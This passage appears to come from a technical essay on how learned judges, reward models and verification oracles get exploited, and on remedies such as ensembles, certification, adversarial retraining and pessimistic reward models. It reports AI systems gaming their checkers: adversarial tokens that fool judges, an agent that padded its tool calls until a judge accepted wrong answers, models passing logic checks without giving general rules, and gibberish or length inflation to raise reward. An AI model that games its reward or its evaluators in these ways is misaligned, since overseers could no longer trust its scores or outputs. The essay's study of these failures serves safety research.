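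Newer judges have this problem too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that an automated search found tokens that pushed the rate of wrongly accepted answers above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer produced rates of at most 58% on Llama-based judges and 23% on Qwen- and Gemma-based ones. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls until the judge accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

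Checkers that aren't neural networks can have such gaps too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the output gave the right result on the listed cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, including GPT-5, often submitted outputs that passed without being general rules. The researchers exposed these outputs by testing them on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o, did not take these shortcuts.

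### Why length is harder to catch

The most common form of reward hacking, producing longer answers, is much less strange. People tend to choose the longer of two answers, so reward models learn to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47, even for reward models whose developers had tried to remove this bias. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

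Optimisation turns this tendency into very long answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The answers also improved, but most of the added length was probably unnecessary, since another training method raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens.

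Length is a spurious cue, like the snow around a polar bear, while the gibberish is closer to an adversarial example. The KL penalty discourages the gibberish much more strongly, because it depends on how unusual an answer is for the original chatbot. Suppose the original chatbot would write high-scoring gibberish once in $10^{100}$ answers. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that always wrote it would incur a penalty of $\log 10^{100} \approx 230$ points, far more than the 26 points by which the shuffled-token attack beat GPT-5 on the Llama version. But if the original chatbot already writes a very long answer one time in twenty, the penalty for always doing so would be only $\log 20 \approx 3$ points.

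With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for gibberish in this example would be 23 points, less than the gain. Training might still never produce the gibberish, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the policy generates. Near-empty answers are a more practical danger, since models already often begin real answers with "Solution".

Human inspection and the penalty tend to miss the same errors. Anyone can see that repeated programming terms are not a story about a dog, but a long, well-organised answer may look better to a careful reader as well as to the reward model, and the people who labelled the training data often chose such answers. Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such corrections redirect the optimisation towards other features that the reward model wrongly favours.

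### What reward models and oracles share

Reward models and oracles are both learned substitutes for human judgment. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies reward models together with search models that rank texts by the cosine between embeddings, the measure CLIP uses. In the paper, an attack on any of these models succeeds if a text that should lose gets the higher score. An attack that puts "ears" above "wheels" for a truck fits this description.

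The most useful lesson for specifications is that a learned model's accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't predict how well it performs when something searches for its errors. A judge with 94% accuracy accepted two-thirds of the empty answers, and a reward model at the top of its benchmark scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The lesson applies to oracles even if the analogy fails elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on the output being text. CLIP's high accuracy on RIVAL10 is therefore little reason to trust an oracle that someone trains against.

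Different judges also make many of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. CLIP models share errors too, so adding oracles to a specification would probably help less than it would if their errors were independent.

The searches differ, though. Reinforcement learning exploits an error only if the policy happens to produce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this to predict which of a judge's errors training will exploit. For one judge, the researchers estimated that two kinds of meaningless answer would earn fewer than 0.17 rewards per training step, and they did not think a training run was worthwhile. A complete solver doesn't depend on chance in this way, although it still never returns the signs that $g$ misses.

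### Where the analogy fails

A proof covers every input in its scope, while reward is averaged over prompts. If a chatbot answered one prompt in ten with gibberish worth 43.78 points and the rest with sensible answers worth 17.48, it would average 20.1, more than the 17.48 it would get by always answering sensibly. But a network fails verification if it breaks the rule on even one image in $B$, no matter how well it does on the others.

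This changes what the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies. A network's measured value is 1 if it satisfies the braking rule throughout $B$, and its true value is 1 if it brakes at every real sign in $B$. Otherwise, each value is 0. Suppose $g$ misses one sign and raises one false alarm. A network that brakes exactly when $g$ outputs "yes" passes the check but drives past the missed sign, while one that brakes exactly at real signs fails the check because of the false alarm. The unsafe network has the higher measured value but the lower true value, so these two values are hackable.

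But if $g$ makes only one kind of error, the specification is unhackable even though it is imperfect. The theorem rules this out for average rewards on the set of all stochastic policies. If $g$ makes only false alarms, any network that passes will brake at all real signs. If $g$ makes only misses, any network that brakes at all real signs will pass, so no unsafe network can rank above a safe one. An unsafe network can still pass and tie with a safe one in the case of misses, so unhackability offers little protection there. The advantage disappears if developers replace the proof with an average, such as the rule-compliance score that Dankworth and colleagues used.

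A language model produces the text that its reward model receives, whereas a classifier normally has no influence on the image that a separate oracle receives. The success rates for gibberish and empty answers are therefore weak evidence of how often a classifier would exploit its specification. They are more relevant to image generators and to attackers who control the camera image.

The rise-and-fall curves probably don't carry over to a classifier with a separate oracle. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to new kinds of answers, but when a classifier is trained on a fixed set of photographs, its oracle gets no new images on which it could err. The CLIP construction is closer to a reward model, because training changes the embeddings from which the oracle extracts concepts. But no one has measured a curve for it either, and the KL divergence between two chatbots has no obvious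 counterpart for two sets of embeddings.

A developer can also stop training once a network satisfies its specification, while a reward has no natural stopping point. This makes specifications safer if training improves the real behaviour before it exploits the oracle's errors. Gao and colleagues' curves show that order, so stopping early would have kept most of the benefit. In the gibberish experiment, however, the text was nonsense the whole time, even as its average score passed GPT-5's and rose to 43.78. The run that ended in near-empty answers is even closer to a specification, because its judge could only accept or reject an answer. Training still collapsed, although the reward had a fixed maximum.

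Nobody knows which would come first for a classifier trained on a rule like "predict truck implies wheels > ears". Shifting the embeddings towards "wheels" is an easy exploit, so it could well come early. If it did, the experiments of Wolf and colleagues suggest that restarting from the original weights would be safer than continuing to train the same network.

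## Ways to narrow the gap and what each leaves open

The remedies that require the least effort don't change the oracle but examine what a finished proof covers. Others add a second oracle or make the first one harder to fool. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on an oracle inside a specification, so most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and chatbots.

### Checking a finished proof

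To rule out vacuous satisfaction, engineers can ask the solver whether the "if" part is ever true. For the braking rule, the solver would look for values that satisfy

$$\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_g \wedge (g(x) = \text{yes}).$$

This query leaves out $f$, so it is smaller than the original. If it is unsatisfiable, $g$ never detects a sign and the proof is worthless. Xie and colleagues report no such check for their fifty traffic-sign proofs.

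A satisfiable result proves much less, because the solver may return an image of static that $g$ mistakes for a sign, and one such image is enough to pass the check. Engineers should therefore also run $g$ on real photographs from $B$ and count how many of the signs it detects.

A proof can cover very little even if real photographs trigger the rule. For example, Mangal and colleagues found no violations in three of their boxes, but each of those boxes covers only a single embedding.

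The wide boxes may also cover fewer new photographs than one would expect. If a box spans the values from $N$ photographs, a new photograph has a $2/(N+1)$ chance of falling outside the range on any one entry. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class and the embedding has 512 entries, so a new truck photograph would fall outside on $512 \times 2/2101 \approx 0.49$ entries on average. If the entries were independent, 39% of new truck photographs would lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The true share, which anyone with the test images could measure, is probably lower because the entries are correlated and can't be negative.

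Engineers also need the oracle's error rate on the images that matter to the proof. For "predict truck implies wheels > ears", these are the images that $f$ wrongly classifies as trucks. ResNet18 misclassified only 163 test images, or about 16 per class. Even if the rule caught all 16 false trucks, it could still miss up to 17% of false trucks in general, at 95% confidence. A useful test would need many more of $f$'s mistakes, perhaps from other datasets.

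### Comparing the two readings of a concept

When the concepts come from $f$'s own embedding, engineers can run CLIP's image encoder on the same photographs and compare the two readings. The comparison needs no labels, so they could run it on millions of images.

The comparison with CLIP would expose the 61 errors that Hu and colleagues traced to ResNet18's encoder, which a rule over concepts is least likely to catch. In another 18 cases CLIP itself was wrong, so its reading would be a poor standard.

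Could engineers build the mapping error into the proof instead? Let $\hat z$ be the mapped embedding and $\hat v$ CLIP's own, both scaled to length one, and let $q$ again be the difference between the scaled concept directions for wheels and ears. If $\hat z$ and $\hat v$ are never further apart than $\delta$, then

$$|\hat z \cdot q - \hat v \cdot q| \le \delta\,\|q\|.$$

So if the mapped embedding puts wheels above ears by more than $\delta\|q\|$, CLIP's own embedding also puts wheels first. But this margin can be large. If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the two concept directions have one of 0.8, then $\delta \approx 0.45$ and $\|q\| \approx 0.63$, so wheels must lead by more than 0.28. In the earlier example, wheels led ears by only 0.03, so the guarantee would not apply.

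The bound is this strict because it allows for the entire mapping error to lie along $q$. Measuring the error along $q$ on real photographs would give a much smaller bound, but it would hold only statistically. Requiring a margin also makes the solver's problem nonlinear, because the length of the embedding no longer cancels.

Mangal and colleagues compared the two readings, but they used the result to show that the alignment is imperfect, not to decide which proofs to trust. Even when the readings agree, CLIP may be wrong. If CLIP relies on the road to recognise wheels, a perfect map from $f$'s embedding will reproduce that mistake.

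### Adding a second oracle

Engineers can prove the rule separately with each of two oracles. Then $f$ has to brake whenever either detector outputs "yes", so the proofs fail to cover a sign only if both detectors miss it. For the truck rule, both oracles have to rate wheels above ears, so a dog that $f$ classifies as a truck passes only if both oracles are wrong about it.

How much this helps depends on how often the oracles fail together. If each misses a share $p$ of the signs and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss a share

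$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

For $p = 5\%$:

| Correlation between misses | Signs that both oracles miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 (the same signs) | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint error. Another drawback is that a false alarm from either detector can now block the proof.

Xie and colleagues recommend using different training data and architectures for $f$ and $g$, and the same advice makes sense for two oracles. But they did not measure how much these differences reduce shared errors, and there are reasons to expect a smaller reduction than hoped.

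In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on the same idea in ordinary software. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This can happen when people working separately find the same parts of a problem difficult.

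The same thing can happen with images. Suppose 10% of stop signs are small and far away, and each of two detectors misses half of these and no others. Each then misses 5% of all signs. Even if their misses among the distant signs are independent, both miss the same quarter of them. That is 2.5% of all signs, ten times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent across all signs. Training on different photographs won't remove this overlap if distant signs are hard in every dataset.

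Reward models show a similar pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) trained chatbots against several reward models at once. This reduced reward hacking, and it worked better when the reward models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Some hacking remained because all the reward models in a group made similar errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises this and related work as showing that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. The more recent estimate that nine leading judges are about as useful as two independent ones also suggests that shared errors limit the benefit of combining models.

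Disagreement between oracles might at least serve as a warning. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and a gold model to score quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on a chatbot's ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on answers designed to exploit one of the two reward models. If oracles behave similarly, disagreement would help detect attacked images but not everyday mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of one and several oracles in a specification.

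### Margins and certificates

To protect an oracle against adversarial examples, one can try to prove that its verdict is constant around a given photograph. Let $s(x)$ again be the difference between the scores for wheels and ears. Suppose there is a number $L$, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that for any two images

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If wheels lead by a margin $m$ on some photograph, only a change of length at least $m/L$ can erase the lead, so every image closer than $m/L$ gets the same verdict. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* how this works for classifiers with many classes. Once $L$ is known, the certificate takes only one run of the network.

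Finding a useful $L$ is harder. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but usually gives far too large a number. Twelve layers with a constant of 2 each give $L = 4{,}096$, and a margin of 0.03 would then certify a radius of 0.000007. Developers can avoid this by designing every layer to have a constant of at most 1. But CLIP wasn't built that way, and the version in the RIVAL10 study uses attention layers, which in their standard form have no Lipschitz constant.

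Researchers have therefore mostly certified CLIP with *randomized smoothing*, which in its original form adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The vote changes only gradually as the image changes, which makes a guarantee possible. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) introduces *Open Vocabulary Certification*, which makes certification about a hundred times faster by reusing earlier computations when someone changes the captions. This would help an oracle, because each new concept brings new captions. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), smoothing alone raised CLIP's average robustness only from 4.0% to 24.7% for changes of length 0.5, and the smoothed model was still vulnerable to changes of length 1. Removing the noise with an image generator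 before classification worked considerably better.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. This suits concept strengths, since they are computed from embeddings. Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the original's, and let $S = (1+\bar c)/2$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker changes the image by at most a length $r$, the smoothed embedding keeps a cosine similarity to the original of at least

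$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The formula requires $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ to be greater than $r/\sigma$.) With $\bar c = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, for example, the similarity can't fall below about 0.75.

One method adds a small denoising network before CLIP and a correction module after it, leaving CLIP unchanged. On 50 ImageNet classes, with a final layer trained for the task, the unsmoothed model was 95.9% accurate. The smoothed model was certifiably correct on 72.6% of images for changes up to length 0.5, and on 50.0% for changes up to length 1. Without the two added modules, the certified figures were 37.0% and 6.6%.

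The results were much worse when CLIP had to pick the right caption for a photograph. It picked correctly for 56.1% of unaltered photographs, but the certified share was only 19.6% at a length of 0.125 and zero at 0.5. More noise raised the share at 0.5 to 9.3%. Xia and colleagues attribute the worse results to small margins, since many captions in this test are close in meaning.

Concept directions come from captions too, and the same calculation is discouraging for them. Take scores of 0.24 for wheels and 0.21 for ears, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two directions. By the formula in Xia and colleagues, the verdict is safe only while the embedding keeps a similarity of at least

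$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{(0.24-0.21)^2}{2(1-0.8)}} \approx 0.9989$$

to the original. To certify even a tiny radius, the noisy copies would need an average similarity above 0.9989. The averages that Xia and colleagues report for CLIP work out at roughly 0.9. Pairs of concepts with larger gaps would do better, but nobody has published such certificates for strength predicates.

The certified changes are also very small. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by one shade produces a change of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$. A certificate for a length of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover all the one-shade attacks that reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.69%.

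The certificate is also hard to combine with a proof about $f$. It applies to the smoothed oracle, whose output is an average over random noise. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to compute that average, and there is no practical way to write it as a formula for a solver. Each certificate also applies only around one photograph, whereas the braking rule has to hold throughout $B$.

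### Certifying changes of meaning

Real photographs often differ in larger ways than a few shades per pixel. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use captions to describe such differences. They take the embeddings of two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". These define a plane in CLIP's embedding space. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second caption and leaves the rest unchanged. If $\varphi$ is the angle, the lead of one class over another is

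$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with constants that depend on the image and the captions. Solving for zero gives the exact angles at which the classification can change. For one photograph, CLIP's answer remained "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then became "samosa".

This is closer to what one would want to know about an oracle, such as whether it still detects a stop sign as fog thickens, and it requires no foggy photographs. But the guarantee covers a path through embeddings, and a real sign in fog may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues compared such paths with sequences of real images and measured the difference in how much of each kept the same classification. The difference was zero for several kinds of change, but 21.3 percentage points for colour in a dataset of textures and 26.8 for viewpoint in photographs of aircraft. Some of the zeros may mean only that the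 classification never changed on either path.

They also work out how large a margin the certificate needs when images and captions don't match perfectly, using the same inequality as for the mapping error above. Here $\delta$ is the largest distance between an image's embedding and that of a matching caption. They tried several values of $\delta$ but did not estimate the real one, which is probably too large. The condition can't hold for any $\delta$ of 1 or more, and matching pairs in CLIP often have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, a distance of 1.18.

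### Stable and wrong

None of these certificates shows that the oracle is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will remain wrong about all nearby images.

A useless oracle is the easiest to certify. A detector that always outputs "no" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so its output is certified for changes of any size. A detector that has learned to recognise the white line in front of a stop sign may also resist every small attack. It can still miss a sign at roadworks where the line has been removed, because that changes the image far more than any certificate covers.

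Researchers partly address this by counting only images on which the model is both correct and certified. But this requires labelled photographs, so the result depends on the test set, as ordinary accuracy does. If every labelled stop sign has a line in front of it, a detector can rely on the line and still have excellent certified accuracy. Certification addresses adversarial examples but does little about spurious cues.

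### Training a reward model against its own exploits

Developers can also retrain the scorer on inputs that fool it. TeCoA and FARE do this for CLIP, using altered photographs. Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, does it for reward models, using answers generated from scratch.

Adv-RM trains a language model to find answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model, $R_2$, scores badly. As long as $R_1$ gives an answer more than the average score for its prompt, the attacking model earns

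$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12 in their experiments. Otherwise it earns much less. An attack counts as successful if the target prefers the new answer to an ordinary one and a judge prefers the ordinary one.

| Target | Successful attacks, human judges | Successful attacks, Llama 405B as judge | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
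| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

The people and the automatic judge disagree strongly in the second row. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that answers that exploit a reward model's errors can also exploit errors in automatic judges. The judge and that reward model are both Llama models, which may have made the problem worse.

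To repair a reward model, they add about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an attack marked as worse, then retrain it from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the experiment with a gold model, the chatbots' best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later.

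The repaired model scored 83.99 on RewardBench, compared with 83.29 for the ordinary one. This small difference fits the earlier evidence that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The method took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. Since Adv-RM looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, it can't find the errors they share.

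One could apply the same idea to a stop-sign detector by training an image generator to produce pictures that one detector accepts and another rejects, but labeling those pictures would be a problem. Bukharin and colleagues assume that a strange answer with a bad score from $R_2$ is worse than an ordinary one, which is usually true. But a strange picture that only one detector accepts may well contain a stop sign, perhaps one covered in snow. A person would have to check the picture for a sign, because otherwise the repair could teach the detector to miss real ones.

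### Pessimism and separate heads

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model give low scores to answers it has no good reason to trust. Their method, PET, repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and adjusts the reward model $r$ to reduce

$$\big(V_r(\text{best of } n) - V_r(\text{reference})\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}(r).$$

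The first part is how far the selected answers outscore those of a reference chatbot. The second part, $\mathcal{L}(r)$, measures how badly the reward model predicts the human preferences in its training data. Scores for the selected answers therefore fall unless those preferences support them.

On a task of summarising online posts, the highest-scoring of several generated summaries was preferred to a human-written one 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. The human summaries still won more often. A chatbot trained against the pessimistic model without a KL penalty also achieved good results. The theoretical guarantee compares the method only with policies that the training data cover.

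A verification oracle has no single pessimistic setting, because some rules become too weak when it misses a concept and others become too weak when it detects a concept that isn't there. A concept that appears in both kinds of rule, such as "octagonal", would need two versions, and both would cause more spurious counterexamples.

An older method, ODIN, aims to remove one known cue, the length of the answer. In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave a reward model two output layers on top of the same network. They trained one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discarded the length layer before training the chatbot. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

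The equivalent for CLIP would be to subtract from the "wheels" direction the part that points towards "road". This takes one line of arithmetic, but a truck's wheels are usually on a road, so the subtraction may remove some legitimate evidence of wheels. Someone also has to suspect first that the oracle relies on roads. Even then, the "road" direction may miss the cue if the oracle relies on something like grey tarmac at the bottom of the picture.

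Adv-RM, PET and ODIN have so far been tested only on language models. Of the three approaches, removing a known cue would be the easiest to try on the RIVAL10 predicates, because the photographs, concept directions and solver queries already exist.
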